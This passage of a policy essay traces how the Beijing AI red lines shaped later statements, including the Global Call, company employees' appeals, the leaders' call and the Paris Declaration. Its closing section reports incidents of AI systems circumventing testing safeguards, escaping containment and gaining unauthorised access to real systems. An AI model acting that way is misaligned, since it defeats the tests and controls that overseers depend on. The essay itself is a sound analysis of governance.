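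Drafting took much longer than in Beijing. One organiser recalled that some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit, but it took about seven months. After long hesitation, the team left out the word "extinction" because most of the former heads of state and the organisations would have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which early signatories and advisers had told them policymakers found more concrete. The organisers faced the same pressure as the Beijing drafters, but have been more open about what they gave up.

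The Call contains no red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted this and described the Beijing list as a separate statement that does set some. The Call's organisers list ten examples of red lines on their website but endorse none of them, and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". They cite the Beijing statement by name and attribute one example, on self-replication, to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists.

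Three of the ten examples correspond to Beijing lines, with changes.

| Beijing line | Closest example from the Global Call | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | A person no longer has to help, only to authorise |
| Power seeking | None | Another example bans systems that nobody could shut down at once after losing control of them |
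| Weapon development | Deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction or violate the weapons conventions | Covers more than design, has no "substantially", and applies to deployment |
| Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Leaves room for controlled use by defenders |
| Deception | None | Another example bans systems that pose as human, which protects users rather than regulators |

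The change to the first line has a large effect, because a company could now automate all its research if somebody authorised it.

Most of the other examples are uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the abuse of children. The organisers credit some of these to older texts, including a 2021 UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted. They also cite the US-China agreement on nuclear weapons, but they stretch it to cover "critical command-and-control decisions", which Biden and Xi did not mention.

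Readers of the announcement criticised its examples as both too broad and incomplete. One considered the lines on self-replication and shutdown "overly broad", because engineers have long used evolutionary algorithms, programs whose parts copy themselves, and control systems designed never to switch off. Another thought the list missed the most important line, a ban on AI far more capable than people. When an organiser replied that the line on self-improvement was meant to apply before that point, the reader asked how that line would work at a company where a human rubber-stamps AI systems' decisions. The Beijing wording does not cover that case either.

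Another reader objected to the organisers using the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, because the treaty had no way to verify compliance and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. An organiser answered that this history was why the Call mentions enforcement and verification.

The Call reached governments quickly. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, reports that Bengio presented it to the UN Security Council that same week, and that almost every member favoured some kind of red line. China's representative wanted AI to remain under human control. Segerie led the campaign, so he had a strong incentive to see support for it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the session by asking for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2026, but he had been asking for that since July 2023, before the Call.

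The organisers then held six workshops in five countries within six months. They report that the same six areas "surfaced independently" each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The results were not very independent, because the campaign ran the workshops and its published examples already covered all six areas.

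### Narrower appeals in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, came out on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported the first count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the statement now has 1,386 signatories (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

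The employees want governments to be able to slow down AI research by AI systems if that becomes necessary. Half of the first Beijing red line covers the same subject, but the employees don't call for a ban. One signatory, Dawn Song of Meta, had signed the Beijing statement as a Berkeley professor. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Supporters of the dialogues hope a joint text will do the same.

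Amodei's signature also suggests that company leaders are more willing to sign a request for tools than a demand for binding rules. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had not signed the Global Call, and that it differed from earlier open letters in demanding binding rules. Amodei signed the request for tools ten months later.

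On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and the campaign group AI Safety Connect published a statement on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. They want governments to limit it "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to turn the companies' own limits into a common threshold that independent experts can check. It also asks them to create an authority with the power to enforce that threshold, give auditors real access, and require companies to report serious incidents.

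This statement covers only self-improvement and is stricter on it than the Beijing list. A company could obey the Beijing line by having a person approve and assist each step, whereas these campaigners want to limit self-improvement even when people approve it. They cite the Global Call but not the Beijing statement. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, including FAR.AI, which ran the Oxford dialogue.

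In October 2026, Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 colleagues asked developers to block internet access by default for AI models that can hack, according to Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*. Bengio and Hinton had earlier signed dialogue statements calling such abilities a red line, but by October some models already had them.

Other appeals have less to do with the dialogues. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, a very different group from those who signed in Beijing. Later that month, AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former presidents and prime ministers published The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public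 good* (2026), which calls for urgency more than it lists limits. More than 60 civil society groups and experts went further than any dialogue by asking for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

### Governments and the end-2026 deadline

Governments began to make their own demands in September 2026. On the 7th, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council. He complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

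Two weeks later, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, whose countries had no one on the dialogues' lists up to Shanghai, but nobody from the United States or China. The call stayed open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 24 September, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

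The leaders want companies to test models before release and let independent experts evaluate them, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They do not use the term "red line" or forbid any kind of system.

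The leaders' wording matches the employees' July statement far more closely than any government text matches the Beijing statement, and whoever drafted the leaders' call had almost certainly read the employees' statement. The employees wrote that "to realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" might need to buy time to "address emerging risks" and "strengthen oversight". The leaders mentioned the ability to "manage emerging risks", then wrote that "to realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now" and "strengthen oversight".

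Some campaigners wanted more. Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies should limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Rebecca Finlay argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the plan for dealing with the risks already exists.

On 9 November, French President Macron hosted a meeting of leaders and AI executives that produced the Paris Declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

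The signatories promised a common way to evaluate advanced models, and the developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training. They listed the Seoul commitments and the leaders' call among the efforts they were building on, but not the Beijing statement or the Global Call. Stanciuc notes that they set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA thought the text was too weak. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, supported it, so two of the Global Call's main backers disagreed about the text.

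Britain wants to take the subject to the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The demand that humans always keep control could become a red line, but a compact on oversight and disclosure would be mostly about procedure.

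The United States and China, whose agreement matters most, have moved less. In 2025, Transformer expected the Global Call to have little effect on governance, largely because of American opposition, and quoted the Trump administration's complaint that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations". Trump's tone has since changed. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

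The Global Call's deadline is therefore about to pass without an agreement. The organisers had set themselves an easier target for the end of 2026. They hoped that either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers would launch talks on a treaty. By early December, neither had happened. The organisers had also hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February, but their progress report mentions only a workshop there.

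In late November, Guterres gave governments another year to agree on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That moves the target to late 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency. The framework could include red lines or omit them.

### The grades

| Later text or event | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
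| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Same people | Zhipu AI took part; older company policies explain the content |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Same wording, in part | "Explicit human approval" |
| Chinese safety framework, September 2024 | Mere sequence | Shares two dangers with the Beijing list |
| Chinese safety association, February 2025 | Same people | Dialogue signatories helped to found it |
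| Global Call, September 2025 | Explicit citation, same people, same wording in part | Cites Beijing; all four founders signed |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Mere sequence | A different coalition |
| Xi's remarks, July 2026 | Mere sequence | Official Chinese concern with control is older |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Same people | Dawn Song |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Mere sequence | Wording matches the employees' statement |
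| Statement on recursive self-improvement, September 2026 | Same people | Cites the Global Call, which cites Beijing |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Same people | Bengio and Hinton |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Same people, as supporters | LawZero; builds on Seoul |
| US-China talks and Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Mere sequence | Shared subject only |

The evidence that the statements influenced others is much stronger for campaigners than for governments. The only explicit citation comes from a campaign that dialogue participants helped to run, and the government texts of 2026 have at most an indirect link to the statements. The scientists' unusual demands, the one-third share of research budgets and the condition on market access, do not appear in the Global Call, the employees' statement, the leaders' call, the statement on recursive self-improvement or the Paris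 Declaration.

There could still be a longer chain of influence, since the Paris signatories built on Seoul and the Seoul ministers may have borrowed a phrase from Beijing. But each link is uncertain. If there is a 56% chance that the ministers borrowed the phrase, and a 20% chance that this affected what the Paris signatories agreed, the chance that the whole chain holds is about 11%. Both figures are invented, and the 20% is probably too high because the Paris signatories cited the company pledges, not the ministers' statement.

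### Incidents and insiders' warnings

The break-ins during tests better explain why governments acted when they did. For more than two years after the Beijing meeting, the scientists' list was public and few heads of government asked for anything like it. The leaders' call, the Paris Declaration, the British proposal and the Shenzhen talks all came within four months of the first disclosures.

The people involved also gave the incidents as their reason. The leaders opened their case in September by citing AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. American state lawmakers described the same events as a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress on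 global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis.

The incidents are only part of the explanation. The employees published their statement on 28 July, the day AISI's security team first noticed the unusual transfers and two days before Anthropic began to disclose its own cases. They were worried about the automation of AI research, which they could see happening at work. The leaders then repeated this warning almost word for word in their call. Company employees had an advantage over the scientists, because a government is likely to take a warning more seriously from people whose employers would lose money by slowing down.

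Supporters of the dialogues can reply that a crisis pushes governments to act, but that governments then turn to plans that already exist. The leaders' proposal for an institution that sets standards and enables verification does resemble what the scientists asked for in Shanghai a year earlier. But many others had proposed something similar, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the leaders took the idea from the dialogues.

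The signatories' personal influence is harder to rule out. Bengio has addressed the Security Council, led the International AI Safety Report and advised governments, and in any of these roles he may have used arguments first worked out with Chinese colleagues in Beijing. Comparing texts would not reveal this. Historians of Pugwash had to wait decades for records and still disagree about what the scientists achieved. The officials who drafted the Seoul statement and the leaders' call are still at work, so researchers could ask them now which texts they consulted.
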